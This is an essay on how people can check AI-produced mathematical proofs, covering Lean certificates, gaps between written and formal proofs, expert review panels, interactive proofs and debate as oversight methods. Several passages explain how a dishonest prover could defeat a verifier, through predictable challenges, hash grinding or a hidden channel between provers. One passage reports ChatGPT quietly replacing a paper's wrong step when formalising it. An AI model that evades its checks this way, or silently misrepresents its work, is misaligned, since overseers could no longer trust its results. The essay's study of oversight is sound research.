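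For a verifier who doesn't trust the prover, this seems the stronger argument. Strangers could check the Riemann proof within a day because they had a file to check, and most of the kernels never had to run Alpöge's code. In Milner's design, a verifier who wants to repeat the check has to run the program that produced the theorem. Such a system can produce trustworthy results, but it gives the verifier no separate proof object to pass to a kernel written by someone else. The drawback of having a file is the one Paulson describes, since this one takes up 61.6 gigabytes.

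His criticism of large kernels still stands. De Moura's colleagues are simplifying Lean's logic and working on smaller kernels. A proof like con-leche's makes a complicated kernel less dangerous, but a simpler kernel is also easier to prove correct.

### When the written proof is not the checked one

Many AI-written results come as an ordinary paper together with a Lean version. A reader may assume that Lean has checked the argument in the paper, but it has checked only the argument in the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a small example how the two can differ. They take the polynomial

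p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the true claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, although p(0) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it quietly used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

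The usual procedure makes such substitutions likely. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. No step checks that the final code follows the paper, and if the paper contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the written proof bounds a pressure term using one measure of the flow, while the Lean version uses two and reaches its bound by a different argument. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to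 each passage, it described the same mismatch after about three minutes.

The mismatches matter to people who want to use the intermediate results in OpenAI's paper. Someone who needs the bound with m + 4 derivatives has only the written argument to rely on. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that such papers go through normal peer review, but they don't say that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and the mismatches cast no doubt on the theorem that Lean checked.

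Buzzard's four questions concern only the main theorem, so they would not catch these differences. A verifier who wants to certify the whole paper has to compare every definition, lemma and step with the code. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid this work, since someone must then check the translation.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is in general even harder than the halting problem. As with halting, a careful reader may still be able to settle a particular case.

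Alpöge avoided such mismatches by releasing no written proof. Rubinstein has since drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The Lean certificate doesn't cover the guide, and thirteen of the guide's steps still lack a full proof.

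## Accepting a proof that nobody understands

The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it. *After the heroes* (Neal McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

A judge may want to know that a claim is true, why it is true, and what else follows from it. A machine check establishes that the claim is true and gives no reason. It does provide some of the consequences. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657

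|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π,

where P(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard estimate of it. There are about 37.6 billion primes below 10¹², and the formula says that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million. Mathematicians could rely on this bound as soon as they accepted the certificate. But other theorems might come from reusing the method of the proof, and for those somebody has to know how the method works.

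Someone can also read every line of a proof without understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that starts where one of his own papers left off. The proof concerns two players who share entangled qubits and must win many copies of a game at once, and how quickly their chance of winning falls as the number of copies grows. Yuen thinks he might check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why the approach made sense in the first place, or what else the techniques could prove.

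### Whether it counts as a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand. They think proofs are special because they give reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians who doubt a theorem can, in principle, check the proof for themselves.

This argument is weaker against Lean than it looks, because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check of the Riemann proof without taking Alpöge's word for it. They must trust a kernel and a machine, but someone who reads a long paper must trust their own attention and usually earlier papers too. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that mathematicians rely on each other for tools from outside their own fields, and that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Their case is better when it concerns ideas, because a readable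 proof passes on ideas that other people can use, while 17 million lines of code pass on very few.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "proof". Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Alpöge's code, released two months after Nesterov's essay, is a proof in essentially this sense. Nesterov draws a comparison with neural networks that beat chess grandmasters, which everyone calls programs even though nobody can say what chess insight their numbers contain. He also admits that mathematicians hardly ever wrote proofs to Hilbert's standard. They used one definition when they boasted about certainty and another in their daily work, which caused little trouble while the same people produced both kinds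 of proof.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives in only when compelled. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but a human skeptic also learns from the exchange, whereas nobody's understanding improves when Lean's kernel accepts a step. Friedman uses the mathematician David Bessis's example of the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point fails, and comes away both convinced and with a better picture of circles.

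Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, takes almost the opposite view of authority in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He argues that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. I think Friedman and Tao are right about different people. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof himself, so he didn't need to trust its author. Most mathematicians only heard that experts had certified it, so they relied on authority, as do most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem. Friedman's objection applies to any theorem one hasn't worked through, with or without Lean.

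### Truth now, explanation later

Aaronson and the Lean community separate the question of whether the proof is correct from the question of whether anyone understands it. According to Torres, Aaronson expects the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, and thinks it will take years to distil the ideas. In its statement, the Lean community certifies that the proof is formally correct and leaves the ideas for future work to explain. They seem clearly right on the narrow question of truth, since none of the objections above gives a reason to doubt the theorem.

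Tao worries that the explanation may never come. In his account, someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work, and finally the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up the early stages far more than the later ones. The website that collects Erdős problems already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to check the work themselves.

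Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition and refereeing. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

On November 20, Tao applied this way of thinking to three AI-assisted results announced that day, ranking them by how well people could digest them. According to Torres, he put first a readable proof that solutions of Euler's equations for fluid flow can break down, second a readable but incomplete argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, and last the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Ranking them by certainty would clearly give a different order, because the Riemann proof had a certificate a day later, while the Navier–Stokes argument still had gaps.

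Tao's rule would also have delayed the Riemann proof. The rule makes more sense for journals than for the release of code, because public code lets other people start working on a proof at once. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he intended to do his best to understand and explain the argument, and that he expected it to become much simpler. McBurnett lists what other people had done by the end of November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its original length. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to families of number systems, though its result still assumes three published theorems.

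These explanations are mostly AI-written too, and no kernel checks them. Tao finds that AI tools tend to explain trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. He also thinks a text can be too polished. A human author's struggle with a step often shows in an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down, and a weak judge needs them more than an expert does.

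One partial test of an explanation is whether people who have read it can adapt the proof to a new case, as anyone who understands the proof should be able to do. Lean can check the adapted version. Axiom's extension is evidence of this kind of understanding, at least in the people and systems that produced it.

### What expert panels find

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An AI system disproved this in May 2026. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper about it. A proof checker could have confirmed the disproof but not explained its significance to other mathematicians.

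On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five reviewed it. The chair, David Gross, has a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem the result belongs to. The written version of the proof alone had 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

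On November 3, the five were still comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On November 25, thirty days after OpenAI's announcement, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that they had checked the first submission and reported on it. They had found two problems that no kernel could have found:

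- The theorem that OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.
- The proof didn't properly credit the earlier work on which it rests.

The weak test matters more for soundness. A kernel would have accepted the theorem either way, and a different theory might have passed the original test. The Riemann proof didn't have this problem because experts had agreed on a formal statement long before, which is one reason certifying it took a day instead of a month.

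This kind of review doesn't scale well. If each of the 722 papers that OpenAI published in October took five people a month to review, the total would be about 300 person-years. Most would need much less, but few fields have five people like these to spare.

The committee also kept the proof to itself during the first part of its review, which caused considerable controversy. Until it released the code, outsiders had only the committee's word, which was much closer to an appeal to authority than a Lean certificate is. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets a proof be published with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they concede that the group applying such a policy shouldn't be the one to set it. On November 25 they released everything else OpenAI had sent them, marked it as unassessed, and listed the problems they already knew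 about.

### The Masullo draft

A readable proof backed by an expert can still fail. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis without any AI. The draft took 12 years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing it.

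About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of different AI models. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean in a public project and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may be slips that are easy to repair. The more serious finding was that the step on which everything else depends is true if and only if the hypothesis is. Unless Masullo can prove that step independently, the rest of the draft only replaces one open problem with another that is just as hard.

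Some of this is unfair to Masullo, who had not planned to publish yet. By his own account, the draft is far from ready (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Still, months of attention from a leading expert had left a favourable impression of an argument with a central gap. Strangers could find where the draft goes wrong because it was readable. They relied heavily on AI and on Lean, however, so unaided human review deserves little of the credit.

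### Where a result stops applying

In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Someone who knows only this fact can't tell which equations such a formula can solve. The equation x⁵ − 2 = 0 has an obvious solution, the fifth root of 2, while no such formula gives the solutions of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Évariste Galois later explained the difference. He assigned each equation a group, which records the rearrangements of its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them, and showed that the structure of this group determines whether a formula exists. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

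The formal statement in a Lean certificate lists every condition the theorem assumes, but a judge who has one still doesn't know what happens when a condition fails. The judge can investigate by deleting a condition and running the proof again. If Lean's kernel still accepts the proof, the theorem didn't need that condition. If the kernel rejects it, the judge can't tell whether the theorem is false without the condition or is true but needs a different proof.

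The same gap affects anyone who oversees AI systems by asking them for proofs. Suppose a system has proved that a program never reveals a secret key, assuming a certain model of the processor, and an engineer then changes one line of the program. An overseer who understood the proof could often tell whether the change matters, but one who has only the certificate must treat the new program as unproved and ask for another proof. This works as long as the prover is available and somebody notices the change.

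The rule gives no protection against changes in something the formal statement doesn't cover. A new chip might match the description exactly but take slightly longer over some keys than others, so that an attacker who measured the timing could work out the key. The theorem would still be true, and an overseer who never learned why the program was safe would have no particular reason to think about timing.

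## Questioning a prover when the full proof is out of reach

A kernel had to go through the entire file to check the Riemann proof. This method works only if a proof exists, the prover has found it and some computer can finish checking it. For many true claims, at least one of these conditions fails, and the verifier may do better to question the prover than to wait for a proof.

### When there is no proof to read

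Some true statements have no proof in the system the verifier trusts. In 1977, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can't prove a true statement about colouring sets of numbers, although slightly stronger axioms can.

Other statements have proofs that nobody could write down. Consider the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic would prove the sentence and, by checking that proof, also disprove it. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by showing that no string with fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of the sentence, but that proof has at least a googolplex symbols. Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent turns the consistency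 argument into a short formal proof.

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a general version of this result, now called the speed-up theorem. It concerns a series of systems that starts with ordinary arithmetic. The next system also covers sets of numbers, the one after that covers sets of those sets, and so on. Each system has proofs of some theorems of the system below it that are so much shorter that no computable function limits the difference in length. According to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Gödel never gave a proof. Others later proved the theorem for length measured in symbols, and Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps. The gap is even larger in steps. For some infinite lists of theorems, a fixed number of steps is always enough in the stronger system, while the number needed in the weaker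 one grows without limit. A verifier who accepts only weak axioms may therefore have to reject a short proof even when any proof from those axioms would be too long to fit in the universe.

No choice of axioms solves the problem for an undecidable question such as halting, because the result of Leitsch and colleagues on proof length applies to all of them. For any computable limit on proof length, some halting program has no proof within that limit.

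Even a computable limit on proof length may be too large to be useful. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, and every true statement in it has a proof, but the known limit on the proof's length grows roughly like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), where n is the length of the statement. At n = 3, this expression is already about 10⁷⁷.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a "verifier theory", which would study people, programs, communities and superintelligent systems as different kinds of verifier. He argues that any verifier can make mistakes, so each one needs another to check it, without end. More checking can raise the probability of being right but never to 100%, and he infers that advanced AI is unverifiable and therefore potentially unsafe. The claim that checking never gives certainty is hard to dispute. How much it matters depends on how small the remaining chance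 of error is and how much work it takes to reduce it, and for some claims both can be calculated exactly.

### Two networks and a hidden coin

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks the prover questions that depend on random numbers and accepts a small risk of error. The test for whether two networks differ in structure, mentioned at the start, is a standard example. Suppose both networks have six points:

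- Network A is a single ring: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1.
- Network B is two triangles: 1–2, 2–3, 3–1 and 4–5, 5–6, 6–4.

Both have six lines, and every point lies on two of them, so simple counting doesn't tell them apart. The prover claims that they differ. One round then goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a network. Suppose it chooses A.
2. It shuffles the labels at random, replacing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 with 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3.
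3. It sends the prover the new list of lines: 4–1, 1–6, 6–2, 2–5, 5–3, 3–4.
4. The prover follows the lines through 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4 and back to 1, finds a ring of six, and answers "A".
5. The verifier compares this answer with its coin.

If B had been the same ring with different labels, the prover could only have guessed. A false claim therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, and 30 rounds with a probability of about one in a billion.

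Anyone can compare networks of six points by eye. With 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to relabel a network, but the verifier only has to shuffle one list per round. The honest prover has the hard task of recognising the network. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *MIP∗=RE* that nobody knows whether two different networks always have a short proof that they differ, so the conversation may achieve something no written proof of reasonable length could.

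An honest verifier already knows the right answer to each question, so it becomes convinced that the networks differ but learns almost nothing else, not even how they differ. This is an even purer case than the Riemann certificate of accepting a claim without understanding it.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sumcheck protocol covers far more claims. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits it to Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The prover claims a total for a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1, and the verifier checks that total while calculating the formula only once.

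Take g(x, y) = x + 2xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true total is 4. All calculations are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. A dishonest prover claims that the total is 5.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x, with y already summed over 0 and 1. The true formula is x + 3x = 4x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends 5x instead. Those values add up to 5, as claimed.
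2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 35, while the true one gives 28. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 35.
3. The verifier asks for g(7, y) as a formula in y. The true one is 7 + 14y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 28. The prover sends 7 + 21y, whose values add up to 35.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 10, and puts it in place of y. The prover's formula gives 217, which leaves a remainder of 15. The verifier calculates g(7, 10) = 147 for itself, which leaves 46. The numbers don't match, so it rejects the claim.

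The prover passes only if the verifier happens to pick a challenge where the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo 101, so this happens for at most one of the 101 possible challenges. Here 5x and 4x agree only at 0. If the verifier had picked 0 in step 2, the prover's false claim would have turned into a true one, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The prover has one such chance for each of the two variables, so it passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

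The verifier must also reject formulas with higher powers of x than the true one could have. Otherwise the prover could send a long polynomial that equals 5 at x = 1 and agrees with 4x at the other 100 numbers, and the verifier would almost never detect the cheating. For a formula with m variables, none raised to a power above d, MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove that the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most m × d / p, where p is the prime number used in place of 101.

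The method saves no work with four terms. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ terms, which would take 13 days to add up at a billion a second. The verifier instead needs 50 short rounds and one calculation of g. If d is 1 and p has 128 bits, the chance of error is about 10⁻³⁷. The prover still has to add up all the terms, but lecture notes from Georgetown University show that the protocol adds little work beyond that, because each round has half as many terms as the one before.

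We can rewrite many claims as claims about sums. If we replace "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x, a logical formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The total over all settings is the number of solutions, so "this formula has no solution" becomes "the total is 0", provided p is larger than the number of settings. The claim that no round trip is under 1,000 miles, which has no known short certificate, can also be written this way, so a strong enough prover can convince a weak verifier of it in a short conversation.

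These figures limit the force of Yampolskiy's argument. The verifier never reaches certainty, but the remaining chance of bad luck is far smaller than the chance of a hardware fault. His regress now concerns whether the protocol's theorem and the verifier's program are correct. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the theorem in Isabelle, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on that proof to check a larger protocol. Isabelle could have a bug, so the regress continues, but each further check adds less. The lack of a formula for "this system is safe" supports his conclusion about AI better than the regress does.

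### What one prover can establish

In 1990 Adi Shamir used sumcheck to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every true "yes" answer, with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier can therefore check such a program's answer in polynomial time, even if the program runs for exponentially many steps.

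This takes the prover an enormous amount of computation. According to MIT's notes, if a computation uses S bits of memory, Shamir's prover needs at least 2^(S × log S) steps. For 100 bits, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps, even if the computation itself takes a microsecond.

In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a protocol, known as GKR, in which the prover's work is only polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work depends mainly on the computation's depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Adding a million numbers in pairs has a depth of 20, so the verifier saves a great deal of work. If each of a million steps needs the result of the one before, the depth is a million and the verifier saves nothing compared with running the program itself.

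### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

A verifier can check still more by questioning two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Suppose that either some division has at least 90% of the lines running between the groups or no division has more than 60%, and that the provers claim the first.

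The verifier picks a random line and sends each prover one of its two ends, chosen at random. Each prover replies with a group, 0 or 1. Their answers must match if they received the same point and differ if they received different points. Honest provers who have agreed on a good division pass at least 95% of the time. If the claim is false, no strategy passes more than 90% of the time. The verifier can tell these rates apart by repeating the test. In 2,000 rounds, honest provers should pass about 1,900 times or more and dishonest ones about 1,800 at most. The typical random variation is only 10 to 13 passes.

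A single prover who saw both questions could always pass by giving the same answer when the points match and different answers when they don't. Two provers who can't communicate have to assign every point to a group in advance, because neither knows which point the other will be asked about. The verifier can then judge from their answers how good that assignment is, without seeing all of it.

In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP, the multi-prover version of IP, equals NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For an input of 100 symbols, a certificate could have around 10³⁰ symbols, but the verifier would need to see only a tiny part of the information the provers hold. The provers still have to find the certificate and be able to answer questions about any part of it.

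### Reading a few bits of a long proof

The work on two provers led to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which applies to written proofs of anything in NP. As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) summarises it, a prover can encode a solution so that a verifier can usefully check it by reading just three randomly chosen bits.

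Reading random parts of an ordinary proof would almost certainly miss a single wrong line, just as random checks of π would miss a single wrong digit. The encoding makes a proof that differs from a correct one in a single place differ almost everywhere. It relies on the same fact as sumcheck, that two different formulas with low powers agree at very few points. Reading three bits gives only a modest chance of catching a false proof, but the verifier can repeat the test. If each test caught a false proof half the time, 20 tests would read 60 bits and miss it about one time in a million.

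The prover has to solve the problem first and then write out the encoded proof, which is longer than the original. It must also fix the whole text before it learns which bits the verifier will read, or it could make up answers to suit each question. In the 1990s, Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali solved this problem with cryptography. The prover first sends a short fingerprint of the encoded proof, which the verifier later uses to check whether the prover has changed any of the bits. The resulting proofs, called SNARGs or SNARKs, are already in wide use, as Chen, Kalai and Xi note in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

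The fingerprint weakens the guarantee. Sumcheck catches a false claim no matter how much computing power the prover has, while a SNARG is sound only against provers that can't break the cryptography. A verifier worried about a far stronger system has reason to care about this difference, especially after the weaknesses AI found in 2026.

### Entangled provers and programs that halt

Quantum physics allows the provers to share entangled qubits. Measuring these sends no message between the provers, but it can coordinate their answers better than any advance agreement. In one game, two players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. Their replies must differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise. Players without entanglement win at most 75% of the time, while entangled players can win about 85% of the time.

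Entanglement can help provers cheat, which makes some two-prover tests unsound, but it also lets honest provers pass tests they would otherwise fail, so the verifier can ask harder questions. Ji and colleagues proved that MIP∗ = RE, where MIP∗ is the version of MIP with entangled provers and RE is the class of problems, such as halting, where a program can eventually confirm every "yes". They showed how to turn any program into a game for two provers. If the program halts, the provers can win every time, and if it runs forever, they win at most half the time. The provers for a program that never halts therefore have at most about a one in a million chance of winning twenty games in a row.

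The proof starts with simple games in which the verifier runs the program for up to n steps and lets the provers win if it halts in time. Ji and colleagues then compress these games. The provers use their entangled qubits to generate the long questions themselves, and the verifier uses short tests to check that they do so honestly. The same effort then covers 2ⁿ steps instead of n. Applying the compression to its own output gives a game with no limit on the number of steps. The verifier's work in that game depends on the program's length, not its running time.

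The number of entangled qubits the provers need grows with the program's running time. Aaronson, in *MIP∗=RE*, writes that any interesting case would require two astronomically powerful quantum computers sharing an astronomical amount of entanglement, so he thinks direct applications are unlikely. No physical device could hold the qubits needed for the six-state machine that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. A Lean kernel can, however, check an ordinary proof that this machine halts.

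### Why a halting oracle cannot use these protocols to prove what it is

A box that prints "halts" could in principle support its answer with such a game, but that would not show that it contains an oracle. *Favorite Theorems* (2024), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the halting time alone would convince a verifier with unlimited time, and an ordinary computer can find that number by running the program. MIP∗ = RE means that the verifier doesn't have to repeat the run, but the provers still don't need an oracle.

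No such protocol exists for proving that a program never halts. If one did, a computer could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It would run the program while searching through finite strategies for the entangled provers, and eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a strategy that won often enough to prove that the program never halts. A commenter on Aaronson's post briefly hoped that the new result would let such provers convince people that the axioms of set theory are consistent, but that would require proving that a search for a contradiction never halts.

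If a polynomial-time verifier questions only one prover, passing its test can't show that an oracle is more powerful than an ordinary computer with enough time. The verifier can have only a limited number of possible conversations, so such a computer could go through them all and find the answers most likely to satisfy the verifier, using only a polynomial amount of memory.

Lin (2025), in *MIPco=coRE*, proves that provers can convince a verifier that a program never halts under a more general model of entanglement, the "commuting-operator" model. In the usual model, each prover has its own part of a shared quantum system. In the commuting-operator model, both provers measure a single system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. These provers can no longer convince the verifier that a program halts.

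Nobody knows how to build such provers, and for some programs they would need infinite entanglement. Tobias Fritz, a mathematician who commented on Aaronson's post, argues that under standard assumptions about quantum fields, separated provers can do only what the usual model allows. Even if he is wrong, each game would settle the behaviour of only one program, so a series of games would have the same limit as any other finite exam.

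### What the verifier has to get right

All these protocols need a precisely stated claim. In the sumcheck example, the claim was only about inputs of 0 and 1, but the verifier had to calculate g(7, 10). This was easy because g had a formula. If g(x, y) had been a person's verdict on one of four cases, there would have been no case (7, 10) to ask about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem become false for computations that consult a black box, such as a person's judgement, so overseers of AI need other methods when the work depends on it.

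The verifier also needs random numbers that the prover can't predict. Numbers from a generator seeded with the time of day may not be random enough. If the prover could predict them, it could work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as a written proof, so interaction would add nothing beyond NP. Suppose the prover in the sumcheck example had known that the first challenge would be 7. It could have sent 35x + 86. Modulo 101, this formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 5, and its value at 7 is 28, the same as the true formula's. The prover could then have answered every later question truthfully, and the verifier would have accepted the false total.

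The random numbers don't always have to stay secret. In sumcheck, the prover sees each one as soon as it has committed to a formula. In the network test, the coin must stay hidden, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any protocol with a fixed number of rounds has a version in which the prover can see the coins, though that version takes some extra work.

Many practical systems replace the verifier's random numbers with a cryptographic hash of the prover's own messages, so that the prover can produce the proof without interacting with the verifier. A dishonest prover can then try different false messages until the hash gives a challenge that the false proof happens to pass. With only 101 possible challenges, this takes about a hundred attempts, so these systems must draw challenges from an enormous range of numbers.

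When there are two provers, the verifier has to keep them from communicating during the test. They may plan together beforehand, so two copies of the same AI model can serve as the provers, but if they had a hidden channel between them, the guarantee would no longer hold. If the provers are 300 kilometres apart and each has to reply within half a millisecond of receiving its question, no signal can pass between them in time, because light takes a millisecond to travel that far. The verifier has to send both questions at the same moment and know where the provers really are.

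## Overseeing work that rests on human judgement

Sumcheck and the methods built on it need the whole claim in mathematical form, and much of what people ask of AI systems can't be put that way. A language model that drafts a long contract makes thousands of choices that are right or wrong only by a competent lawyer's judgement. Even misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Having an expert read every draft closely would be too expensive, especially in training, which requires verdicts on many drafts. Scalable oversight is the study of how weaker overseers can supervise more capable AI systems, and part of it tries to adapt interactive proofs to this kind of work.

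### Programs that ask a person

Theorists describe such work as an oracle-aided computation, which is an ordinary program with one extra instruction. The instruction sends a question to an outside source, called an oracle, and gets the answer back in a single step. The oracle may be a person, a laboratory test or the web, and the program has no access to how the oracle produces its answers. To check the contract, the program might send each clause in turn to a lawyer and accept the contract if the lawyer judges every clause sound.

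A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because the sumcheck protocol needs a formula. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement is too strong for tasks like factoring, which mathematics describes completely, but it seems right for the contract.

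In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no system with a single prover can efficiently check every oracle-aided computation, even if the prover's computing power is limited. For example, a program might use a person as its oracle, asking 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reporting whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A prover can reverse the result by changing one answer, and a verifier that asks the person 100 of the questions again has only a 1% chance of catching the change. Encoding the answers doesn't help, because the verifier can compare them with the person's real opinions only one question at a time.

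Getting round this result takes an extra assumption. The oldest one is a second prover that disagrees with the first.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle what is left.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of eight studies on caffeine and learning have no clear flaws. The right answer is four. One debater, Alice, says five, and the other, Bob, disagrees.

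1. Alice has to state the count after the first four studies, and she says three. The true count is two, so Bob disputes the first half.
2. Alice says the count after study 2 is one. This is true, so Bob disputes her claim that studies 3 and 4 raise it from one to three.
3. Alice says the count after study 3 is two. This is also true, so Bob disputes the last step, which amounts to the claim that study 4 is sound.
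4. The judge reads study 4, finds the flaw and declares Bob the winner.

At least one half of Alice's account must be wrong wherever she puts the lie, so an honest Bob can trace it to a single study. If her total had been right, she could have told the truth in every round, and Bob would have ended up disputing a sound judgement. With a million studies, the debate takes 20 rounds instead of three, but the judge still reads only one study. The method relativizes because nobody needs a formula for the judge's opinion. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debaters with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, with or without an oracle.

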